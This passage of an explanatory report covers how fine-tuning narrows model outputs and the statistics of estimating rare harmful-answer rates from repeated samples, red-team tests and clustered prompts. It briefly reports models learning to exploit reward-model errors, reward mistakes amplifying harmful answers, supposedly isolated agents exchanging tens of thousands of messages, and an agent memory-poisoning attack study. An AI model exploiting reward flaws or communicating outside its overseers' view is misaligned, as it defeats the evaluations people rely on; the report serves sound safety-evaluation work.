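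Real training may also stop far from the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of β values, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. When they adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave both numbers equal probability, many runs produced the two about equally often. This is good evidence that the choice of objective affects diversity, but the formula does not fully explain the original collapse, because under it equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

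Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. In a simplified model without a KL penalty, they show that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, pᵢ/pⱼ, changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, but the more probable one gains faster because its probability multiplies a. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. That goes too far if every possible answer earns the same reward, since a is then zero and nothing changes. While the model still gives some wrong answers, however, the more common correct answer does pull ahead. A KL penalty opposes this drift, although it may not work as intended in practice. Shah, Obando-Ceron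 and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, implements the penalty in a way that does not optimise the stated objective. Another implementation they examined has, on average, no effect on the direction of training, so it amounts to having no penalty.

On more realistic tasks, fine-tuning can reduce diversity much less than the theory allows. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to creative prompts. It averaged 4.01 kinds before training, 3.96 after training with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, with standard errors of about 0.25. Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning stage, so in theory the optimum would keep only the highest-scoring answers, but average diversity barely changed.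 School mathematics was an exception, where the Instruct line lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage.

### A worked example with a rare harmful answer

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01 on every prompt in some population, and all harmless answers to a prompt earn the same reward. On most prompts, the reward model scores the harmful answer 1 point lower than the harmless ones, so the formula multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−1/β). On the remaining prompts, the reward model wrongly gives the harmful answer the same score as the harmless ones, so its probability stays at 0.01. The table gives the results for both groups, and the average rate if the second group makes up 1% of prompts. This example illustrates the formula and does not use measurements from any model.

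| | Reference model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) where the reward model penalises the harm | 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| p(x) where it misses the harm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ratio between the two kinds of prompt | 1 | about 150 | about 22,000 |
| Average rate μ | 1% | 0.017% | 0.010% |

Before training, every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful answer. Training with β = 0.2 cuts the average rate of harmful answers by a factor of 60, but about 60% of those that remain come from the 1% of prompts whose harmful answers the reward model misses. Because these prompts already account for most of the average, halving β lowers it by only another 40%. It also makes the gap between prompts far larger. An evaluator who tests 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 37% chance of picking none of this 1%, and sampling more answers to the same 100 prompts does not change that.

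The example assumes that all harmless answers earn the same reward, which is rare in real training. When the rewards differ, a harmful answer that isn't penalised can become more common. Suppose β = 0.2 and the reward model scores half of the refusals 1 point above the other half, perhaps for politeness. A harmful answer that scores as well as the polite refusals rises from 1% to about 2%. If it scores only as well as the less polite ones, it falls to about 0.01%. The refusals narrow in exactly the same way in both cases.

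### Suppressed, unchanged or amplified

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning suppresses unlikely answers comes from harmless ones, so an answer can become very rare without being bad. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt required a uniform choice among options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. For some prompts, the gap between the model's scores for the options exceeded 14 nats, which makes one option over a million times as likely as another at temperature 1. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning with checkable answers often improves a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding at least once in several, as one would expect if training removes less common correct solutions.

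The formula predicts that fine-tuning suppresses harmful answers wherever the reward model penalises them. The experiment by Angell and colleagues is consistent with this but does not test it, because they did not sample from any model before its safety training.

A rare behaviour could also keep the same probability while ordinary answers narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed in small simulations that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. For p(x) to stay constant, the harmful answer's exp(r/β) must also equal the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, which would be a coincidence if harmless answers earn different rewards. Supervised fine-tuning is more likely to produce this result, since it can strongly narrow the harmless answers, while removing a small harmful tail would barely reduce the training loss. But this weak pressure does not guarantee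 that the tail's probability stays the same, because training on other answers changes parameters that also determine the probability of the harmful one, and could move it in either direction.

Amplification is easy to produce in theory. If the reward model scores the harmful answer 1 point above the harmless ones, the formula raises its probability from 1% to 60% at β = 0.2. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a simulation with two good answers, in which the higher-reward one started out less likely (about 0.003 versus 0.017). The formula predicted that it would become the more likely one once β fell below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. Real reward models do make the kind of mistake that would amplify a harmful answer. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some inputs fool them and that language models can learn to exploit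 this.

A rare answer can become more common without a higher reward for its content. Suppose 1,000 equally likely refusals share 99% of the probability, and a single harmful answer with fixed wording has the other 1%. The harmful answer is about ten times as likely as any one refusal, so typicality bias favours it. With γ = 2 and equal true rewards, its probability rises to about 9%. If the refusals instead shared one wording and the harmful answers were spread over many, the same bias would make harmful answers much rarer.

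These harmless choices and simulations show that fine-tuning can greatly change the probability of unlikely answers, but they don't show whether it makes a particular harmful answer more or less likely. Finding out requires estimating p(x) on the same prompts before and after each stage of training. Olmo 3's published checkpoints make this possible, but it would take thousands of draws per prompt from each checkpoint.

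## Are repeated samples from a narrowed model still independent?

Two draws from a narrowed model can match word for word and still be independent, because independence only requires that the result of one draw doesn't change the probabilities for the next. This holds if the model, prompt and decoding settings stay fixed and each draw uses its own random numbers. Such draws estimate p(x) as well as draws from a model with varied answers would. Using the same draws to estimate the average rate μ is harder, because all draws on one prompt share its p(x).

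### Alike but independent

Suppose a loaded die shows a six on 99.99% of throws. Almost every throw repeats the one before, but no throw influences another. After a thousand sixes in a row, the chance of a different number is still 0.01%. Samples from a model that almost always gives the same refusal are independent in the same way. A thousand refusals should change an evaluator's beliefs about p(x), but they don't change p(x) itself.

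Collision probability, C, is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. A value close to 1 reflects a narrow distribution of answers and is no evidence that the draws are dependent. Dependence would make some pairs of draws match more or less often than C predicts. One way to look for it is to compare pairs drawn seconds apart with pairs drawn on different days. If the draws are independent and the model hasn't changed, both sets of pairs should match equally often.

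The variety of the harmless answers does not affect the Monte Carlo estimate of p(x), which is still right on average and has variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/n. Suppose two models both have p(x) = 0.001, but one spreads its refusals over 100 wordings while the other always refuses in the same words. In a test of 1,000 draws, each model has a 37% chance of never showing the behaviour, a 37% chance of showing it once and a 26% chance of showing it more than once.

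Removing duplicate answers before counting would be a mistake. If 999 draws give the same refusal and one gives a harmful answer, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.1%. Removing the duplicates would leave one refusal and one harmful answer, raising the estimate to 50%.

### When the prompts are sampled too

To estimate μ, an evaluator picks prompts at random from a population and takes one or more draws on each. Before the evaluator picks a prompt, a draw has probability μ of showing the behaviour. If the first draw shows it, the prompt probably has a higher p(x) than most, so a second draw on that prompt is more likely than μ to show it too. Skobelev and colleagues note that draws that are independent given the prompt need not be independent after averaging over a shared random prompt.

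To calculate the size of this effect, let Y and Y′ be the results of two draws on the same randomly chosen prompt, each equal to 1 if the draw shows the behaviour and 0 if not.

- Each equals 1 with probability μ, the mean of p(x), so each has variance μ(1 − μ).
- Given the prompt, the draws are independent, so both equal 1 with probability p(x)². Averaged over prompts, this is E[p(x)²].
- Their covariance is E[p(x)²] − μ², which is the variance of p(x) across prompts.

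Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single result gives the intra-cluster correlation:

ρ = Var(p(x)) / [μ(1 − μ)].

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the denominator of ρ as the sum of Var(p(x)), which comes from differences between prompts, and the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which comes from chance variation between draws on one prompt. So ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the choice of prompt.

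If p(x) is the same on every prompt, ρ is 0. Because p(x) is a probability, p(x)² is at most p(x), and the two are equal only when p(x) is 0 or 1. The average of p(x)² is therefore at most μ, so Var(p(x)) is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). This means ρ reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when each prompt either always or never triggers the behaviour.

If one draw shows the behaviour, the probability that another draw on the same prompt also shows it is μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is close to ρ when μ is much smaller than ρ. With μ = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, seeing the behaviour once raises the chance of seeing it on the next draw from 0.1% to about 10%.

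Advice about repeated draws can seem contradictory because it depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that pooling several answers to the same question violates the assumption of independent draws. This warning applies when an evaluator treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and wants the population average, but not when the evaluator wants p(x) for one prompt. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, relates the error to pseudoreplication, a term from experimental science for counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. It also cites work showing that the need for a correction depends on how researchers chose the units, and not only on whether results within a unit are correlated. For example, if an evaluator cares only about the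 313 StrongREJECT queries, the choice of queries adds no error, however much p(x) varies among them.

### The same average rate with different risks on each prompt

Suppose an evaluator picks 100 prompts at random and takes 100 draws on each. The table shows the chance of finding no events for each of three hypothetical models with μ = 0.001. Each model would produce an average of ten events in 10,000 draws.

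| Distribution of p(x) over prompts | ρ | Chance of seeing no event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every prompt | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 on one prompt in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 on one prompt in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

For the model in the top row, all 10,000 draws are independent, so the chance of seeing no event is 0.999 to the power 10,000. For the model in the bottom row, events appear only if the test includes a prompt that triggers the behaviour, so the chance of seeing none is 0.999 to the power 100. If the test includes one such prompt, the evaluator sees 100 events and estimates μ at 1%, ten times its true value. The estimate is right on average for both models, but its standard error is about 0.03% for the top one and 0.3% for the bottom one.

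An evaluator who found nothing might apply the rule of three to all 10,000 draws and report with 95% confidence that μ is below 0.03%. For the bottom model, 90% of tests would lead to this false report, although the true rate is 0.1%.

If the evaluator instead used a newly chosen prompt for each of the 10,000 draws, the chance of finding nothing would be 0.00005 for all three models. The problem therefore comes from reusing prompts on which p(x) differs. The variety of a model's wording doesn't affect these chances, which would be the same even if the top model worded every refusal identically and the bottom model worded every answer differently.

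### What narrowing does to ρ

For common behaviours, narrowing tends to push p(x) towards 0 or 1, which raises ρ. Miller gives an example in which lowering the temperature has this effect. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right, p(x), is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance of p(x) is 1/12, which gives ρ = 1/3. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance of p(x) triples to 1/4, and ρ becomes 1.

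Narrowing can also change the average rate. In another of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and moving from temperature 1 to 0 raises the average from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller therefore advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. Fine-tuning involves more than a change of temperature, but it can sharpen a distribution in much the same way.

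For rare behaviours, the effect of lowering the temperature on ρ depends on how p(x) varies across prompts. Suppose again that the model answers with one of two tokens, and that the rarer token has p(x) = 0.001 on every prompt. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers p(x) to about one in a million, and ρ stays at 0. Now suppose that one prompt in 1,000 has p(x) = 0.9 while the rest have 0.001. The same change raises the 0.9 to 0.99 and lowers the 0.001 to about one in a million, so ρ rises from 0.43 to 0.99.

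ρ also cannot exceed the largest value of p(x). If p(x) is at most m for every prompt, the average of p(x)² is at most m × μ, so ρ is at most m. For example, if no prompt triggers a behaviour more than 1% of the time, ρ for that behaviour is at most 0.01, however narrow the model's answers are.

The earlier example of an imperfect reward model shows why a small ρ can still matter. After training with β = 0.2, 1% of prompts produced about 60% of the remaining harmful answers, but ρ rose only from 0 to about 0.006 because p(x) on those prompts was still just 0.01. The effect of ρ on the variance of the estimated average rate grows with the number of draws per prompt. With 10,000 draws on each prompt, a ρ of 0.006 makes the variance about 60 times what it would be if all the draws were independent.

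A few risky prompts can largely determine ρ. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws to 56 of the 313 queries. If p(x) were 0.001 on each of those 56 and zero on the rest, ρ would be 0.0008. If one of the 56 had p(x) = 0.5 instead, ρ would be 0.45. Both cases are compatible with the count of 56. Risky prompts are also hard to identify by reading them, since Angell and colleagues report that even non-adversarial rewording of a query can change p(x) by several orders of magnitude.

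A loss of diversity can also leave ρ unchanged. If fine-tuning replaces 100 wordings of a refusal with one but leaves p(x) the same on every prompt, then μ, Var(p(x)) and ρ do not change.

### Measurements before and after fine-tuning

The closest measurements are of success at tasks rather than harm. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their fine-tuned versions on three benchmarks, with 128 attempts at every task. In the WebShop benchmark, a model has to find and buy a product in a simulated online shop. In BFCL, it has to complete requests by calling software tools. The table shows how often the largest Gemma 4 model tested (31 billion parameters) succeeded at the tasks.

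| Benchmark and model | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, base | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| WebShop, fine-tuned | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| BFCL, base | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| BFCL, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 9.5% | 16.5% |

On both benchmarks, this model had mixed results on most tasks before fine-tuning and uniform results on most tasks afterwards. The largest models of the other three families shifted less, and still had mixed results on at least half the tasks in each of these two benchmarks after fine-tuning. Across all three benchmarks and the largest model in each of the four families, the average share of tasks solved every time rose from nearly zero to 37%, and the average share never solved also rose.

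Oh and colleagues do not report ρ, but their figures imply a minimum for the fine-tuned model. On WebShop it succeeded in about 40% of attempts, so μ(1 − μ) is about 0.24. Only the 30% of tasks with mixed results contribute to the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), and each contributes at most about 0.25. That average is therefore no more than about 0.075, and ρ is at least about 0.69. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for the base model, so how much ρ increased, if at all, is unknown.

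Oh and colleagues also tested the base and fine-tuned models with different set-ups. They gave the base models a special prompt and a program that converted their text into tool calls. Without this help, six of the eight base models they tried scored zero on BFCL. The fine-tuned models used each benchmark's default set-up. Some of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models may therefore come from the prompt and program rather than the training.

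Some small models moved in the opposite direction. For Ministral-3-3B on WebShop, the share of tasks with mixed results rose from 32.6% to 68.6%, while the share never solved fell from 67.4% to 31.2%. Oh and colleagues attribute this to small models learning basic skills during fine-tuning, such as writing tool calls correctly. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it occasionally, it has gained a capability and its results have become less uniform.

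Zhou and colleagues measured ρ, but not before and after fine-tuning. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems at temperature 0.3. For the 14 models with consistent settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. Averaged over all 16 models, 79.7% of problems had the same result on all five runs. If every problem had p(x) = 0.5, the expected share would be about 6%.

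These high values of ρ alone do not show that the models had lost diversity. Even a model whose answers vary widely will almost always solve trivial problems and almost never solve impossible ones, so ρ depends on both the problems chosen and the model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that chance would account for a larger share of the variance on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

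A high ρ is also desirable for some purposes. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the correlation alongside accuracy as a measure of how consistently an AI agent performs. They argue that developers who replace one component of a larger system should trust an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also improves. But when an agent is more consistent, repeating a task gives an evaluator less new information about the average rate.

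No one seems to have published a measurement of ρ for a harmful behaviour before and after fine-tuning. Sorting prompts by whether their results are uniform, as Oh and colleagues did with tasks, would not work for rare behaviours. If p(x) = 0.001 on every prompt, ρ is 0, but 88% of prompts would show no event in 128 draws and so appear never to trigger the behaviour. Estimating ρ requires estimating the average of p(x)². The standard unbiased estimator uses pairs of events on the same prompt, so it stays at zero until the behaviour has occurred at least twice on some prompt.

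### Draws that really do depend on one another

Samples from a single prompt can be dependent if they share something random besides the prompt. For example, if the model is asked for ten answers in one response, each answer becomes part of the input for the next. The model may avoid repeating itself or may continue with similar answers, so a harmful first answer could make later ones either less or more likely to be harmful. The share of harmful answers among the ten also does not estimate p(x), because every answer after the first is conditioned on earlier answers as well as the prompt.

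Reusing the opening of an answer has much the same effect as reusing a prompt. Suppose 99% of answers to a request open with an apology and never turn harmful, while the other 1% open differently and turn harmful half the time. Then p(x) = 0.005, and a thousand separate draws have a 0.7% chance of containing no harmful answer. If an evaluator instead samples one opening and generates a thousand continuations from it, that chance rises to 99%. Serving software often stores its calculations for the prompt and reuses them, but this does not make the answers dependent, because the model still makes new random choices for each one.

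Repeated samples are not independent if they reuse the same random numbers. Sampling software usually generates these numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. If an evaluator runs a prompt 1,000 times with only ten different seeds, and the software is otherwise deterministic, they get ten answers repeated 100 times each, and the effective sample size is ten. A provider that returns stored answers to repeated requests would cause the same problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that such caching would break their assumption of independent runs, as would changes in the provider's service during the test. They did not monitor for either. They also submitted all requests in batches without knowing the order in which the providers processed them, so they could not check for changes over time.

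Answers can differ without being independent draws from the intended distribution. Didenko and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. When the company used software whose calculations did not depend on how many requests the server processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical. The variation had come from server conditions, which several runs may share. The frequencies of those 80 answers would not estimate p(x) at temperature 1.

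AI agents, models that use software to carry out tasks over many steps, can also influence one another through shared files or tools. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When agents communicate, one agent's chance discovery can change what hundreds of others do. A thousand runs may then provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones, even if every run started from the same prompt with its own seed.

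## How much can many samples from a few prompts prove?

More samples from the same prompts make an estimate of the average rate μ more precise, but only up to a limit. The remaining error comes from the choice of prompts, and only more prompts can reduce it. How soon an evaluator reaches the limit depends on ρ, the correlation between two samples from the same randomly chosen prompt.

### The design effect

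Suppose an evaluator picks m prompts at random and takes k draws on each. Write σ² for the variance of a single result, which is μ(1 − μ). The sum of the k results on one prompt has variance kσ² from the individual draws, plus ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of draws. Dividing by k² gives the variance of that prompt's average:

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Averaging over m prompts divides this by m. If all mk draws were independent, the variance would be σ²/(mk), so clustering multiplies it by

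1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of draws by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate μ with the same variance.

With ρ = 0.1, ten draws on one prompt estimate μ as precisely as 5.3 independent draws, a hundred as precisely as 9.2 and a thousand as precisely as 9.9. As k grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, which here is 10, but never exceeds it. An evaluator with 100 prompts therefore cannot get more precision than 1,000 independent draws would give. At ρ = 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, the limit is 1.34 independent draws per prompt. At ρ = 0.001 it is 1,000, so repeated draws stay useful for much longer. The limit applies only to estimates of μ, not to estimates of p(x) on one particular prompt.

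### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance. Current practice largely follows Miller, who in 2024 introduced language model evaluators to clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that estimates the effect of clustering from the results themselves. If s̄ is the average of all n results, the formula is

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

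where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results in the same cluster. When results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller tried the formula on benchmarks that contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and its clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave roughly the precision of 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, with three or four questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

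When an evaluator repeats prompts, each prompt is a cluster. Miller advises averaging the draws on each prompt first, then computing the standard error from the spread of those averages. When p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ρ = 1/3, two draws per prompt cut the variance of the estimate by a third compared with one draw, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds, which agrees with the 1/ρ limit.

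*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that automates the correction by resampling whole clusters to compute intervals. It credits Miller with showing the size of the problem, but attributes the threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, whereas Miller measured it on different questions about the same passage. Repeated sampling could raise the error by more or less than that, depending on k and ρ.

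### Ten ratings worth less than two

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how little repeated answers can add. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with the correct one. Each model rated 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 ratings.

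On the 150 items from a benchmark balanced between right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Doubling the ratings to twenty would help only slightly. By the formula, twenty ratings from the least correlated judge would be worth 1.89 independent ones, and no number of ratings from that judge would be worth more than 1.99. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for right and wrong answers, so it reflects differences in how hard items were to judge rather than in the correct verdict. They saw no clear relation between ρ and model size.

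Ignoring the correlation made their error estimates badly wrong. They first fitted a model that treated ratings as independent once the correct verdict was fixed. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and item set. They then fitted a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1). On the balanced items, its intervals were about twelve times as wide and contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 cases. On a harder set of items, they contained it in only 12 of 21. Most of the misses there came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which the model rules out.

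These ratings were of items for which both verdicts are common, so their values of ρ do not apply to rare behaviours, for which ρ cannot exceed the largest p(x). The study is more relevant to the judges used to count rare behaviours. If a judge's mistakes are this consistent, asking it ten times about the same flagged answer will remove few of its false alarms.

### Why effective sample size misleads for rare events

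Putting the effective sample size into formulas for independent draws can give misleading results. With μ = 0.001, ρ = 0.1 and 100 draws from each of 100 prompts, the design effect is 10.9, so the 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of 917. The formula for independent draws then gives a probability of 0.999 to the power 917, or 40%, of seeing no event.

A beta-binomial model gives a very different answer. Let p(x) follow a beta distribution with parameters a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.009 and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ = 8.991, which has the required μ and ρ. The probability that k draws on one random prompt all miss the behaviour is the average of (1 − p(x))ᵏ, which works out as

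b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

For k = 100 this is 0.977. Raising it to the power 100, for 100 prompts, gives about 10%.

Other distributions with practically the same μ and ρ give other answers:

| Distribution of p(x), or method | Chance of no event in 100 × 100 draws |
|---|---|
| 1 on one prompt in 10,000, 0.0009 on the rest | 0.01% |
| Beta distribution | 10% |
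| 0.1 on one prompt in 100, 0 on the rest | 37% |
| Effective sample size of 917 | 40% |

The effective sample size is the same in every row because it depends only on the variance of the estimate. A few prompts with a high p(x) can account for most of that variance. The chance of seeing at least one event also depends on the many prompts with a low p(x). On those prompts, repeated draws are nearly as good as draws on new prompts. In the top row, the rare prompts that always trigger the behaviour produce almost all of the correlation, but the small risk on every other prompt makes a test with no events so unlikely.

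No distribution with this μ and ρ can give more than about a 37% chance of an empty test, so the shortcut slightly exceeds the highest possible value. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the shortcut generally overestimates this chance for rare behaviours. It therefore gives a cautious bound on μ after an empty test if ρ is known, but it is a poor way to judge what a planned test could detect. Under the beta distribution, the test above would reveal the behaviour 90% of the time, while the shortcut gives 60%.

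### An empty test cannot estimate ρ

When no draw shows the behaviour, every prompt's average is zero. The results don't vary between prompts or within them, so estimating ρ means dividing zero by zero. The clustered standard error is also zero, and resampling whole prompts does not help because every resample contains only zeros.

An upper bound on μ then depends on the ρ that the evaluator assumes. The table gives the 95% upper bound when 100 draws on each of 100 random prompts produce no events.

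| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Bound from effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.58% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The 3% bound holds for any distribution of p(x). A hundred draws on a prompt are at least as likely to reveal the behaviour as one draw, so the chance that it never appears across the 100 prompts is at most (1 − μ)^100. This is the rule of three applied to 100 prompts instead of 10,000 draws. To claim a tighter bound, an evaluator needs outside information about ρ, perhaps from a related behaviour that is common enough to measure. Such evidence is only suggestive, because two behaviours of the same model can have very different values of ρ.

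Counting trials by cluster instead of individually can change a published result substantially. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found no events in 141 trials of an attack on AI agents. The upper bound on the event rate was 0.0265 if the trials were independent, but 0.299 if each of the nine clusters counted as a single trial.

### What a clean test does to the odds

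An evaluator can also ask how strongly a clean test favours one rate over another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* does this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For n independent trials with no harmful answer, the ratio is

((1 − μ₁)/(1 − μ₀))ⁿ,

where μ₁ is the higher rate and μ₀ the lower. A ratio of 1 means that the result does not favour either rate. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the higher one a probability of 44%.

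The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common behaviours. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 7%. Reducing the ratio to 0.1 takes 458 prompts at these rates, 4,602 if both rates are ten times lower, and 46,049 if they are a hundred times lower.

These figures depend on comparing each rate with half that rate. A test of 520 prompts with no failures cannot distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%, but it is strong evidence for 0.05% over 1%, since that result is only about 0.007 times as likely at 1%. The paper therefore argues that safety benchmarks have some value, and that evaluators should state which rates a benchmark can rule out.

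A single harmful answer among the 520 would favour a rate of 0.001 over one of 0.0005 by a ratio of 1.54. This is a modest change in the odds, but larger than a clean test produces. If the higher rate is above about 0.0013 and the lower rate is still half of it, a clean test is the stronger evidence.

These ratios all assume approximately independent trials, but sets of test prompts often contain many variations on a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template. A beta-binomial calculation then raises the ratio from 0.77 to 0.83, so the clean test is even weaker evidence.

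When a red-team tester adapts each prompt to the model's previous answers, the prompts are not at all independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts. One trial can still be informative if the tester is good. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one. If fixed prompts elicited the behaviour at a rate of 0.001 from unsafe models and 0.0005 from acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 of them, all unsuccessful, to provide the same evidence. To measure the campaign's success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator would have to run the same kind of campaign on a model known to have the behaviour, and few developers report doing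 so.

The paper's author, Bandana Kaur, works at the research arm of a security firm, APIsec, and acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. Its more practical contribution is a reporting template. For each clean result, evaluators would state:

- what counts as one trial, and the number of trials and events in that unit;
- how many answers they sampled per prompt;
- ρ, either estimated from the run or given as an upper bound;
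- an exact upper bound that treats the trials as independent, next to a bound that allows for clustering;
- the likelihood ratio, and the claim that it supports.

The template asks for a beta-binomial or similar interval and warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula. It leaves a gap after a clean run, when evaluators cannot estimate ρ from the results and would have to take an upper bound from other data or count prompts instead. Current reports are far from meeting even the simpler requirements. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measure with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on how much results depended on one another.

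### How many draws per prompt?

Repeating a prompt can still be worthwhile, because a new prompt often costs more than another draw. Someone has to write the prompt, check that it belongs to the intended population and perhaps decide what would count as a harmful answer. Let c be the cost of adding a prompt and d the cost of one draw, including judging the output. With m prompts and k draws on each, the total cost is m(c + kd), and the variance of the estimate is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)/m.

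For a fixed budget, m is proportional to 1/(c + kd). The variance is therefore proportional to

(c + kd)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = cρ + d(1 − ρ) + kdρ + c(1 − ρ)/k.

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and since their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

k = √[(c/d) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If each prompt uses as much of the budget as 100 draws and ρ = 0.1, the best number of draws per prompt is k = √900 = 30. The table shows what different values of k would achieve with a budget equivalent to 13,000 draws.

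| Draws per prompt | Prompts | Total draws | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 118 | 1,180 | 621 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 769 |
| 100 | 65 | 6,500 | 596 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 109 |

Taking 1,000 draws per prompt gives the least information about μ, even though it gives the most draws. The choice matters less near the optimum, where taking 10 or 100 draws per prompt instead of 30 loses about a fifth of the effective sample size. This helps because evaluators usually have to guess ρ, and the best k depends on it. With the same costs, the best k would be about 100 if ρ were 0.01, and 10 if ρ were 0.5. Evaluators who already have a large pool of real user queries pay almost nothing for a new prompt, so they should use a different one for every draw.

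The formula minimises variance, so an evaluator who mainly wants to see a rare behaviour at least once may prefer a different k. With the same budget, μ = 0.001 and the beta distribution used earlier, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once peaks at 78%, with about 70 draws per prompt. At 30 draws per prompt it is 74%, so using the formula lowers the chance only slightly.

### Prompts, runs and actions

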